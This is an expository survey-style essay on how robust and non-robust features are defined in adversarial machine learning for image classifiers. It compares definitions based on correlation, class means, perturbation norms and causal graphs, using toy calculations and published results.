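Whether correlation or accuracy is the better measure depends on what one wants to know. A classifier of the kind Ilyas and colleagues describe adds up feature values, so a feature that is rarely large but usually right when it is large can contribute meaningfully to the score, and correlation captures this. Accuracy shows how well a feature would classify on its own.

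### Class means or class overlap

Theorists often avoid these choices by assuming more about the data. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, treat each input number as a feature and study linear classifiers against an ℓ∞ adversary, mainly to find out whether adversarial training settles down. They make two assumptions:

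- The average of each input number x_i is μ_i in the class +1 and −μ_i in the class −1.
- Within each class, the input numbers are independent of one another.

A feature is then non-robust if |μ_i| ≤ ε, and robust otherwise. The adversary can shift every input in a class by ε towards the other class, so |μ_i| ≤ ε means that it can bring the two class averages together.

When the classes are equally common, the rule nearly agrees with the correlation definition for a single input number. It differs at the boundary |μ_i| = ε, and it has no usefulness requirement, so it also counts pure noise as non-robust. The symmetric averages put the zero point midway between the classes, whatever their sizes, so the rule correctly counts x2 as robust when 90% of labels are +1 and the budget is 0.1.

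The input numbers can be judged separately because they are independent. Without independence, a robust classifier may need a feature that looks useless by itself. Suppose the first number is y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the second is that same noise. The second number averages zero in both classes, so it is non-robust by the rule, but subtracting it from the first gives y exactly. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.25 can change the difference by at most 0.5, so a classifier that uses both numbers is always right under attack, while one that uses only the first is right 77.3% of the time.

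Balcan and colleagues also describe an alternative definition, based on how much the adversary can make the classes overlap. A feature is non-robust if some allowed change brings its distribution in one class within a chosen distance of its distribution in the other. The distance could be total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This definition and the rule about averages give different verdicts in two cases.

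If the class averages are 2.1ε apart, each is 1.05ε from the midpoint, so the feature is robust by the averages rule. An attack that shifts each class by ε towards the other leaves the averages 0.1ε apart. If both classes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of ε, the total variation distance between them is then 0.04, and no classifier that sees only this feature can be right more than 52% of the time. By the overlap definition, the feature is non-robust for any cut-off above 0.04.

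In the other case, the classes have the same average but different distributions. For example, x might always be 0 in class +1, and be 1 or −1 with equal chance in class −1. Both averages are zero, so x is non-robust by the averages rule. But with a budget of 0.25, attacked values stay within 0.25 of zero in class +1 and at least 0.75 from zero in class −1. These ranges don't overlap, so x is robust by the other definition.

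A linear classifier cannot use that difference in shape, so the averages rule gives the right answer for the classifiers that Balcan and colleagues study. In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, the function x is useless because it has no correlation with the label, but 0.5 − |x| is also a feature, and after scaling it has a usefulness of 1 and a robust usefulness of 0.5. Their definition measures one particular way of using an input number, whereas the overlap definition measures the information in it. The overlap definition requires choosing a distance and a cut-off, and the verdict can change with either.

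### More than two classes

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two labels and say that extending them to more labels is straightforward. Later papers extended the definitions in several ways that are not equivalent.

Crawford and colleagues let a feature return one score for each class, and define usefulness as the average score of the correct class. Robust usefulness is the same average after an adversary has made that score as low as possible. The formula does not centre the scores, so a feature that gives every class a score of 1 on every input has a usefulness of 1 and is perfectly robust. The formula also leaves out the scores of the wrong classes, so an adversary who keeps the correct class at 1 and raises another class from 0 to 2 changes the predicted class without reducing robust usefulness.

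Mouton and colleagues judge a feature against one class at a time. A feature for class c is non-robust if an attack makes it correlate with some other class instead, so a feature that the attack only turns into noise is neither robust nor non-robust. Comparing one class with all the rest also makes the labels unequal, and the zero point can then change the verdict. With ten equally common classes, for example, 10% of inputs are in the class and 90% are not.

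The choice of classes matters even for a signal that no attack can affect. A perfect wheel detector for CIFAR-10 would return 1 for automobiles and trucks and 0 for everything else. Its usefulness after centring and scaling would be 0.4 for the question "automobile or not?" and the same for "truck or not?", where the highest possible value for such uneven labels is 0.6. If the data set contained only automobiles and trucks, its usefulness would be zero. Usefulness depends on both the function and the labels, so relabelling the same photographs can create or remove useful features.

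### Features that several classes share

Adversarial training can discard a robust feature because several classes share it. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) studied this in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, using a model with three classes and six input numbers. Each class has one number of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. For any input, the three numbers that its class owns or shares are Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the other three are zero. None of the six numbers is fragile in the usual sense.

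The classifier gives each class a score equal to w1 times its own number plus w2 times the sum of its two shared numbers, where neither weight can be negative. It is trained adversarially with an ℓ∞ budget ε below μ/2. The loss is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, plus a small penalty on large weights. Training provably makes w2 positive when ε is below a threshold ε₀ and exactly zero when ε is above it, while w1 stays positive in both cases.

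The threshold comes from comparing the correct class with one rival. The gap between their scores contains the correct class's own number and the one shared number that the rival lacks, since they both have the other shared number and it cancels. The adversary can reduce each of these two contributions by 2ε before weighting, by lowering the number that favours the correct class and raising the one that favours the rival. On average, the correct class's own number therefore contributes w1(μ − 2ε). But the loss depends on whichever rival is closer, so the shared number that counts is the smaller of two random ones, and its average is μ − σ/√π instead of μ. The shared features help to reduce the loss only if

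μ − σ/√π − 2ε > 0

The threshold for the shared features is therefore ε₀ = μ/2 − σ/(2√π). With μ = σ = 1, it is 0.218, compared with 0.5 for the features that belong to one class. At a budget of 0.25, training drops the shared features and keeps the others, although all six numbers have the same mean and standard deviation when they are present.

Wei and colleagues argue that dropping the shared features is a mistake. They proved that raising w2 from zero up to w1 always makes the correct class more likely to outscore a given rival under attack. With μ = σ = 1 and a budget of 0.25, that probability rises from 69.1% to 76.0%. But the classifier must outscore both rivals at once, and the probability of doing so falls from 69.1% to 63.4%. Dropping the shared features is therefore the right choice in this example, and the theorem about one rival overstates their benefit.

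Wei and colleagues' theorem on softened labels is easier to interpret. Label smoothing assigns a small part of the target probability to wrong classes. In their model, only shared features give wrong classes a positive score on unaltered inputs, so smoothing rewards the use of these features. They proved that smoothing raises the threshold at which training drops shared features.

The evidence that shared features help real networks is mainly experimental. Wei and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Its robust test accuracy peaked at 47.8% and fell to 42.5% by the end of training. Over the same period, a measure of how far different classes relied on the same last-layer features fell from 25.6 to 9.0. Neither figure dropped much when they used the softer outputs of another network as labels. However, as Wei and colleagues point out,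 networks also memorise their training images late in adversarial training, and this could reduce both robust accuracy and sharing.

### One class against everything else

Some classifiers have to recognise one class and reject all others, including classes missing from the training data. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, trained small networks to distinguish drones from everything else. The negative training images were birds and airliners, and the test set added negatives such as cranes and jeeps. A feature's usefulness depends on which negatives one averages over, because a signal that separates drones from birds may not help separate them from jeeps.

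Lau and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with three networks, using the labels "drone" and "not drone" and ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25 and 0.5. The new MobileNetV3 and ResNet18 networks were almost perfect on altered test images, but EfficientNetB0 was no better than chance. Lau and colleagues concluded that some networks learn features that are both fragile and useless for the task. Such features fall outside the definition of a useful, non-robust feature.

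But the tests don't quite match the definitions. Success on altered test images shows that a network can learn the pattern in the alterations, not that it can predict the label of an ordinary photograph. On the original test images, all three new networks performed at chance when the budget was 0.5, including the two that had done well on altered ones. Performance on the original images improved as the budget shrank. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 is about eight times the usual 8/255, so these attacks could change the picture much more than the ones behind the CIFAR-10 results.

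The useless features may have a simpler explanation. Lau and colleagues took the main body of each network, already trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, and trained only a new final part on drones. Features in the main body could therefore be useful for ImageNet but irrelevant to drones.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) makes dependence on the task part of the definition. It defines features as filters that turn one image into another, for example by keeping only its edges or textures. A filter is useful for a way of learning if a network that learns from the filtered images in that way produces representations from which a linear classifier can predict the label. It is "truly useful" only if this holds for several ways of learning, not just for training on labels. This is a sensible test of whether a signal captures something general about images, but it is less relevant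 to why a particular classifier fails, because an adversary can still reverse a signal that helps only with supervised classification.

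## How the verdict depends on the perturbations allowed

Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a robust feature leaves the set of allowed perturbations to be chosen for each problem. That choice can matter as much as the feature itself. Switching the adversary from the ℓ2 norm to the ℓ∞ norm can make a robust feature non-robust and a non-robust feature of the same data robust.

### Two features that trade places

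Suppose the input has 10,001 coordinates and the two values of the label y are equally common. Each of the first 10,000 coordinates is 0.01y plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The last coordinate is 0.3y plus noise with standard deviation 0.3. Feature A is the average of the first 10,000 coordinates, and feature B is the last coordinate.

Averaging 10,000 independent noises divides their standard deviation by 100, so A is 0.01y plus noise with standard deviation 0.01. In both features, the size of the signal equals the standard deviation of the noise. On unaltered inputs, both therefore have a usefulness of 0.707, and the sign of each matches y 84.1% of the time.

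By Goh's formula, a linear feature is robust when its signal exceeds the budget times the dual norm of its weights. A has 10,000 weights of 0.0001 each, so its dual norm is 0.01 against an ℓ2 adversary (the Euclidean length of the weights) and 1 against an ℓ∞ adversary (the sum of their absolute values). B has a single weight of 1, so its dual norm is 1 against either adversary.

| Feature | Signal | Largest shift, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Robust usefulness | Largest shift, ℓ∞ budget 0.02 | Robust usefulness |
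|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.354 | 0.02 | −0.707 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.471 | 0.02 | 0.660 |

Against the ℓ2 adversary A is robust and B is not. Against the ℓ∞ adversary it is the other way round.

The dual norm measures how much an adversary can shift a given feature per unit of budget. An ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 0.5 does best against A by moving all 10,000 coordinates by 0.005 each, which shifts the average by only 0.005. Against B, it can move a single coordinate by the full 0.5. An ℓ∞ budget limits each coordinate separately, so an ℓ∞ adversary can move all 10,000 by 0.02 and shift A by twice its signal. That change has a Euclidean length of 2, four times the ℓ2 budget. But the ℓ∞ adversary can't move any one coordinate by more than 0.02, which hardly affects B.

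An average of n coordinates that each carry a signal μ stops being robust at an ℓ2 budget of μ√n, but at an ℓ∞ budget of μ however large n is. Pooling weak signals therefore protects against ℓ2 changes but not against ℓ∞ changes. The earlier sum of 400 signals of size 0.01 was non-robust at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 because its limit is 0.2. With 10,000 such signals, the limit would be 1.

### What happens as the budget grows

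| Budget | Robust features |
|---|---|
| ℓ2 below 0.3 | A and B |
| ℓ2 from 0.3 to 1 | A only |
| ℓ2 of 1 or more | neither |
| ℓ∞ below 0.01 | A and B |
| ℓ∞ from 0.01 to 0.3 | B only |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3 or more | neither |

Every useful linear feature is robust for a small enough perturbation budget and non-robust for a large enough one, so calling a feature non-robust without giving a budget is not very informative.

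The robust usefulness of a linear feature falls linearly as ε grows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019), a study of how robustness varies with ε, describes the effect of the norm on linear classifiers as "purely a matter of compression and elongation". Switching from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ compresses A's line by a factor of 100 and leaves B's unchanged, so the ranking flips. For nonlinear classifiers, the choice of norm can also make a qualitative difference.

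Any classifier that is robust at some ℓ∞ budget is also robust at the same numerical budget in ℓ2, because the largest change to any coordinate is never more than the Euclidean length of the whole change. This guarantee is of limited use, because the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is about sixteen times the usual ℓ∞ one.

### Facing two adversaries at once

A classifier could use both A and B, but it can't always be robust to both kinds of perturbation. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved a result of this kind for a problem introduced by Tsipras and colleagues, in which one coordinate is strongly correlated with the label and many others are weakly correlated with it. They compared ℓ∞ with ℓ1, the norm that adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates. For suitable budgets, no classifier has better accuracy than guessing when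 averaged over the two attacks.

Their argument carries over to A and B if the ℓ2 budget rises slightly, to 0.6. The ℓ2 adversary can then move the last coordinate's average from 0.3y to −0.3y without changing the others. The ℓ∞ adversary, still at 0.02, can move each of the other 10,000 averages from 0.01y to −0.01y without changing the last coordinate. Inputs of class −1 after the first attack then have the same distribution as inputs of class +1 after the second. A classifier can therefore gain accuracy against one adversary only by losing it against the other, and its accuracy averaged over the two is at most 50%.

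Tramèr and Boneh also considered an adversary who slightly rotates or shifts the picture. They modelled this as a reshuffling that moves the strong coordinate to one of N positions, with N = 49 for shifts of up to three pixels each way. An average like A stays the same when its coordinates change places, but B fails if its coordinate moves and noise replaces it. In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained to resist several kinds of change usually made 5 to 10% more errors than networks trained against one kind.

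### An adversary who changes a few coordinates completely

The ℓ0 "norm" of a change counts how many coordinates it alters, with no limit on how far each one moves. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, studied an adversary limited only by this count, on two Gaussian classes with averages μ and −μ. Altering one coordinate is enough to defeat any linear classifier, since a huge value there dominates the sum. Goh's formula is uninformative here because the penalty is infinite, and A and B are both non-robust.

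The 10,000 faint coordinates still hold robust information, but only a nonlinear feature can extract it. One such feature is a majority vote in which each coordinate counts as a vote for the class that matches its sign. The majority is right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than A. An adversary who rewrites ten coordinates can change at most ten votes, which lowers accuracy only to 72.5%. Delgosha and colleagues use a more refined version that discards some coordinates, multiplies the others by their weights, drops the k largest and k smallest products, and sums the rest, where k is the number of coordinates the adversary may change.

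An adversary can destroy the signal altogether by changing a small fraction of the coordinates. When a coordinate's value has the sign that the true label favours, the adversary sometimes replaces it with a random value. It picks the probability of replacement so that the final value has the same distribution under both labels, and so carries no information about the label. Two Gaussians centred at 0.01 and −0.01 overlap almost entirely, so the adversary needs to replace only 0.8% of the values, or about 80 coordinates out of 10,000. In general, the threshold for d equally weak coordinates is about √d changes, up to logarithmic factors. When d is large, a classifier can neutralise the attack almost completely if the adversary changes far fewer coordinates than this, but no classifier can beat guessing if it changes far more.

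The strongest coordinates are the ones worth discarding. In one of their examples, the first coordinate has an average of d^(−1/3) and the others have averages of about d^(−1/2), which are 0.046 and 0.01 when d = 10,000. A classifier that keeps the first coordinate has a guarantee against roughly d^(1/3) changes, and dropping that coordinate raises this to roughly √d. The ℓ∞ rule of Balcan and colleagues does the reverse, counting a coordinate as non-robust when its average is too small.

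The threshold isn't always sharp. Delgosha and colleagues arranged the coordinates in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the same total strength in each block. The adversary could erase the small blocks of strong coordinates with little of its budget, but needed much more to erase the large blocks of weak ones. As the number of coordinates d goes to infinity, a budget of about d^(1/4) reduces the best possible accuracy from 84.1% to 76.0%, and larger budgets reduce it further. In such cases, whether a given coordinate is worth using depends on the budget and on how strong all the other coordinates are.

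### Fog, blur and other changes that nobody chose

Fog changes every image in a fixed way, not one chosen by an adversary. The change is large in any norm, but people still recognise the picture. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature, here a neuron's output on an image, as γ-robust to such a corruption if the corruption moves it by less than γ. The paper measures this movement as the size of the change in the feature divided by the size of the change in the image.

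The definition involves neither the label nor a worst case. A smaller γ makes it stricter, whereas in the definition by Ilyas and colleagues a larger γ does. A neuron with the same output for every image satisfies it perfectly, though such a neuron is useless. Defining stability without labels predates the 2019 definitions. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) calls a function robust for a data set if its output at each data point changes little when the point moves by a bounded distance, which again depends on the chosen metric.

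A feature can be unstable under a perturbation and still correlate with the label. Suppose a crude fog adds 0.02 to every coordinate of every input. A rises by 0.02, which is 1.41 times its root mean square, while B rises by 0.047 times its own. A's correlation with the label is still 0.707, because the shift is the same for both classes and the labels are balanced, but its sign is now right only 57.9% of the time. A therefore looks robust to this fog when judged by correlation, and fragile when judged by stability or accuracy.

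Yang and colleagues found that stability matters for classification. In a trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, the share of robust features fell with depth under both noise and fog. They split the neurons of the first layer into a more stable half and a less stable half, switched off one half at a time, and refitted the last layer on clean images. The network that kept the more stable half lost less accuracy across 15 types of corruption. Their training method, which favours stable neurons, cut the corruption error of a larger network, ResNet-50, from 76.7 to 72.4, but also lowered its accuracy on clean images from 75.7% to 74.5%.

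Robustness to an adversary doesn't carry over to all corruptions. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training helps CIFAR-10 networks against noise and many blurs but hurts them on fog and contrast changes. Under the most severe contrast change, it lowers accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%. Yin and colleagues explain that noise mostly disturbs fine detail, while fog and contrast changes alter the broad, slowly varying parts of the picture, which adversarially trained networks rely on more.

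This explains the general pattern well, but Yin and colleagues found an exception. They trained a network with random noise that had the same mix of fine and broad variation as fog, and its accuracy under the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% after standard training. So even perturbations designed to resemble fog in one respect were a poor guide to the effect of fog itself.

### Is non-robustness a property of the data?

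The swap between A and B supports an objection to the whole vocabulary:

1. People choose the norm and the budget.
2. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on that choice.
3. So non-robustness is not an intrinsic property of the data.

The first premise is hard to dispute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, calls the norm ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". The calculations above show that the second premise holds.

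A feature's robust usefulness depends on the perturbations allowed, but once the norm and budget are fixed, it is a fact about the data and does not depend on any trained network. Toxicity likewise depends on the species and dose, but it is still a factual matter. Ordinary usefulness, the other half of the definition, does not depend on a norm.

Ilyas and colleagues accept the conclusion and build on it. They call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon" because some features that predict the label are fragile under a notion of similarity that people selected. They also analyze a Gaussian model in which vulnerability comes from a mismatch between that notion and the geometry of the data. In their view, robust and interpretable models require building human preferences into training, since those preferences won't be learned from the data alone.

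That reply depends on the norm approximating what people notice reasonably well. If it doesn't, "non-robust" no longer means "fragile in a way people would find surprising", which was the point of the term. The evidence for this assumption is poor. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no pixel norm, for any p from 0 to infinity, fitted human judgments of small changes. The norm with p = 3 came closest, and three more elaborate measures did no better.

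Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed altered photographs to people for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal they saw. The changes had an ℓ2 norm of at most 30, and random noise of that size does not disturb people's perception. Changes computed from a standard network hardly affected the answers, while changes of the same size computed from an adversarially trained network altered about 90% of them. A budget of 30 is large, about 20 brightness steps per colour value if spread evenly, so this result doesn't discredit the usual small budgets. But *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports, from inspecting successful attacks on an unusually robust classifier, that some changes within 8/255 in ℓ∞ also alter what people see.

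When the allowed perturbations include some that change the true label, the definitions misclassify features in both directions. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) analyses a toy problem, slightly simplified here, in which one number is 0.5y and defines the class. Another number equals y for 99% of the inputs in the data set, but only because whoever assembled the data removed the unusual cases. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6, the number that defines the class has a robust usefulness of −0.2 and counts as non-robust, while the accidentally correlated number has a robust usefulness of 0.38 and counts as robust.

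Tramèr and colleagues found the same thing in practice with handwritten digits. One classifier was proven to keep the correct answer on 87% of test images under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. They made changes within that limit that, according to human judges, turned one digit into another. The classifier agreed with the judges on 63% of 100 automatically generated examples and on 12% of 50 that one of the researchers had drawn by hand. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the classifier would give the same answer even when the digit had changed.

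The obvious remedy is to choose a better perturbation set. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) measure a change by how far it moves an image towards training images of other classes, relative to the distance at which the label would change. Heavy blur and noise then count as small changes, and turning the object into something else counts as a large one. But this makes the perturbation set depend on the labels and the available training images. Other researchers measure distance using neural networks that imitate human judgments, but those networks also have adversarial examples.

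Any remedy is also limited by the difficulty of finding the right distance. A distance is aligned with people if, for every image x, all the images they would label the same as x are closer to x than any image they would label differently. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. This is because, given the distance and one labelled example of each class, one could classify any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest example.

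## Non-robust features as non-causal features

The definitions of non-robust features so far depend on how far an adversary can move them. Some researchers instead classify features by why they predict the label. They argue that a network is vulnerable because it relies on parts of the input that correlate with the label but don't cause it.

Photographs of ducks usually show water. A *causal graph* for these photographs and their labels is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The bird has an arrow to the image and another to the label "duck", because the annotator looks at the bird. The water has an arrow only to the image. An *intervention* sets one variable by hand and lets the others respond as usual. If someone pastes the duck onto a desert, the label stays "duck", but if they replace the duck with an eagle, the label changes. The link between water and the label is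 a *spurious correlation*, which helps prediction as long as ducks stay near water but fails under an intervention on the background.

### CausalAdv

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, applied this idea to adversarial examples. They divided the causes of an image X into content C, which causes both the image and its label Y, and style S, which causes only the image and is statistically independent of content. They based this causal graph on general knowledge because learning one from data as complex as images is very hard.

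The graph represents the attack as another variable, the perturbation E, which is added to the image. Arrows point to E from the image, the label and the network's weights, because an attacker who knows the network uses all three. Setting E to zero gives ordinary data. Replacing the rule that generates E with one that picks the allowed change that raises the loss most, while leaving the rest of the graph unchanged, gives what is called the adversarial distribution.

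Style tells us nothing about the label in this graph until we also know the image. For example, let c be the label, +1 or −1, let s be +1 or −1 by a separate coin flip, and let the "image" be the single number x = c + s. On its own, s is useless for predicting the label. But if x is 0, then s and the label must be opposite, so s gives the label away. Zhang, Gong and colleagues argue that networks learn associations of this kind. They write the probability of a label given an image as a sum over styles:

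P(Y | X) = Σ P(s | X) · P(Y | X, s)

An attack could change either factor. Changing the first would require visibly altering the style, such as the texture, which a tiny perturbation can't do. They conclude that attacks change the second factor, the link between style and label for a given image, and that this explains why some features are useful but not robust.

I doubt that the graph supports this explanation. A feature that measures style alone has a usefulness of zero, because style is independent of the label. It can help only in combination with content, like the pure-noise number that a classifier could subtract from a noisy signal. Yet in the fixed-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, the network learned fragile signals that predict the label by themselves, and in this graph any such signal must carry content. The conditional link also disappears if the image fully determines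 its style, because fixing the image then fixes the style and leaves no correlation between style and label.

### From the graph to a training method

The training objective has two parts. One brings the label probabilities for attacked images close to those for ordinary images. The other, with a weight λ, does the same for each style separately:

minimise over θ: d( P(Y|X), P_θ(Y|X̃) ) + λ · E_s[ d( P(Y|X,s), P_θ(Y|X̃,s) ) ]

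Here X̃ is the attacked image and d measures the distance between two distributions. Nobody can compute these distributions directly, so Zhang, Gong and colleagues replace the distances with ordinary classification losses. The main classifier trains on attacked images and, optionally, on unaltered ones, while a second classifier tries to predict the label from an estimate of the style. Without the second classifier and the unaltered images, the method is the same as the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

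They estimate style from the network's last hidden layer. They take content to be the linear combinations of its units that produce the class scores, and style to be linear combinations uncorrelated with those, plus Gaussian noise. They assume that the layer's values are Gaussian, so uncorrelated combinations are also independent, as the graph requires.

The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a 20-step PGD attack. TRADES is a common variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's prediction under attack.

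| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.56% | 51.92% |
| Adversarial training with style term | 80.42% | 54.44% |
| TRADES | 81.39% | 53.64% |
| TRADES with style term | 81.22% | 54.55% |

A larger network gained about as much under AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks. Its accuracy rose from 49.58% to 51.56% with adversarial training and from 52.46% to 54.09% with TRADES. These were good results in 2021, though far below the best in Bunzel's 2026 comparison.

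The gains are weak evidence for the causal account. The method defines content as whatever the network uses to predict the label, so a fragile feature that only correlates with the label counts as content if the network relies on it. In practice, the style term trains the network so that the directions its main classifier ignores also predict the label under attack. That might improve robustness whether or not those directions are related to style.

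### Other graphs and other meanings of "causal"

In CausalAdv, content causes the label. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) reverses the direction, so that the digit someone means to write causes the image. The image is also caused by variables that an adversary cannot manipulate, such as handwriting style, and variables that an adversary can manipulate, such as shifts and rotations. A valid attack intervenes only on the manipulable variables. In this model no part of the image causes the label, so "non-causal" can only mean a part of the image that the label did not produce.

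They built a model that generates images from these causes and classifies a new image by finding the label that would best explain it. Trained only on unaltered handwritten digits, it withstood norm-bounded attacks much better than an ordinary network. But they acknowledge that such attacks may not be valid by their own definition, because the perturbation depends on the label and might change the true class. They also used synthetic data to test what happens when the graph is wrong, treating some effects of the label as if the label did not influence them. Accuracy fell, but the model still beat an ordinary network when the errors were not too severe.

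For text, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) uses a different graph, in which hidden factors such as writing style cause both the text and its label. Style then predicts the label without content, which it cannot do in CausalAdv's graph. This graph therefore fits the idea of a useful non-robust feature better than CausalAdv's.

Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, borrow a method from economics. Educated people earn more, but ability may raise both education and earnings. Living near a college makes people more likely to study and has no obvious direct effect on pay, so economists can use it as an *instrument* to isolate the effect of education. Kim and colleagues' instrument is the change that an attack makes to a network's internal features. They train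 two small networks against each other, one to produce the most damaging feature changes and the other to recover features that still lead to the correct label, which they call causal. Using these causal features as an extra training target raised a large network's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.6% to 49.5%. Adding the same target to the strongest of their five baseline methods raised accuracy by one point, to 51.3%.

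The instrument is questionable. It should be unrelated to the hidden factors, but it is a change that an attacker computes from the image and its label. To check that this change has no direct effect on the outcome, Kim and colleagues fed it alone into the rest of the network and got 0.0% accuracy. Accuracy so far below chance means the change reliably points away from the right answer, so it carries information about the label.

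*CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024), a method for detecting adversarial examples, uses "causal" in a sense further from the usual one. It defines a network's filter as causal if removing the filter makes the network less confident in its prediction. Under this definition, a filter that responds to a fragile pattern and produces a wrong answer would also count as causal.

### Does non-robust mean non-causal?

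Different causal models can generate the same data, as *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) points out. In the original two-signal example, the label comes first and shifts x2. The order can be reversed by drawing x2 from the same overall distribution, setting the label to +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−160·x2)), and generating x1 from the label as before. The joint distribution of x1, x2 and y is identical, but x2 now causes the label. The usefulness and robust usefulness of x2 are the same in both versions, because their definitions depend only on the joint distribution and the budget.

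The two distinctions therefore cross, and every combination has an instance.

| | Causes the label | Only correlates with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust** | The overall shape of a handwritten digit, for a small budget | The water behind a duck |
| **Non-robust** | x2, when x2 determines the label | A faint pattern from a camera used for only one class |

The toy problem of Tramèr and colleagues, with its fragile defining number and robust accidental correlate, fills two of the cells by itself.

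A defender of the causal account could object to the lower left cell. If x2 determines the label, moving it from 0.2 to −0.05 makes the true label −1 with a probability of 99.97%. A classifier that follows x2 is then right about the altered input, and counts as wrong only because the definition keeps the old label. I think this objection is correct, but it helps the causal account less than it might seem. If the adversary may never change a cause of the label, then a feature built only from causes can't move, and "causal features are robust" is true by construction. The converse, that every correlate is fragile, also requires an adversary who can replace the whole background. Nobody trains against that set of changes, and the usual norm budgets allow only much smaller ones.

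### Adversarial training can increase reliance on correlates

If vulnerability came from spurious correlations, training it away should make a network rely on them less. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found the reverse in many cases. They began with linear regression on Gaussian data, where only the "core" inputs determine the outcome and the spurious inputs merely correlate with them. The adversarial loss works out as

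0.36·σ² + (0.80·σ + ε‖θ‖_*)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the prediction error on unaltered data and ‖θ‖_* is the dual norm of the weights. A model can thus lower its loss by shrinking the dual norm, even if some weight goes to spurious inputs.

Suppose a spurious input is an exact copy of a core one, so that weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same predictions. Against an ℓ2 adversary, the dual norm of the weights is 1 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so training spreads the weight across both inputs. Against an ℓ∞ adversary, the dual norm is 1 for both, so spreading the weight has no advantage. But if the copy is three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on the copy alone gives the same predictions with a dual norm of 1/3, and ℓ∞ training will use the copy instead of the original. Moayeri and colleagues conclude more generally that ℓ1 and ℓ2 training increase reliance on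 spurious inputs, while ℓ∞ training does so only when those inputs have the larger scale.

They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks on images with swapped backgrounds. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than standard networks when the new background came from a random class instead of the same one. For a ResNet50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5, the relative loss was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% after standard training. They also tinted CIFAR-10 images so that a slight red or green shift correlated with the class. Strengthening this correlation made the network more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had it too. They call the view that vulnerability stems from spurious correlations "incomplete", but acknowledge that the backgrounds they studied may differ from the correlations that others blame.

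The medical-image study of Mouton and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. On tissue slides with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, adversarial training raised accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78%, although it lowered accuracy on unaltered slides by 12 points. Networks trained only on non-robust features were barely better than chance on corrupted images in four of the five data sets, so these features often fail under ordinary corruption too. But blur and noise degrade both causal features and merely correlated ones, and they leave the link between a background and a label in place. Moayeri and colleagues compared corruptions with shifts that break such correlations. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, adversarially trained networks lost accuracy roughly in proportion to their lower standard accuracy. They lost more than that on photographs of household objects in unusual settings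 and poses, where the familiar correlations fail.

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) work out when the trade-off appears. In their model, one Gaussian signal always agrees with the label, and another agrees only with probability ζ, for example 95%. The test data are balanced, so the second signal doesn't help there. Each signal has a *separability*, which is high when its two clusters lie far apart relative to the noise. To keep the mathematics manageable, they fit the best linear classifier to clean data, perturb the data once against it, fit a second classifier to the result, and compare the two classifiers on the balanced test data.

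When the spurious signal was more separable than the invariant signal and ζ was high, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations made the second classifier worse on balanced data. When the invariant signal was more separable, ℓ∞ perturbations improved the classifier, even with a strong spurious correlation. ℓ∞ perturbations also helped across a wide range of separabilities when the spurious correlation was moderate.

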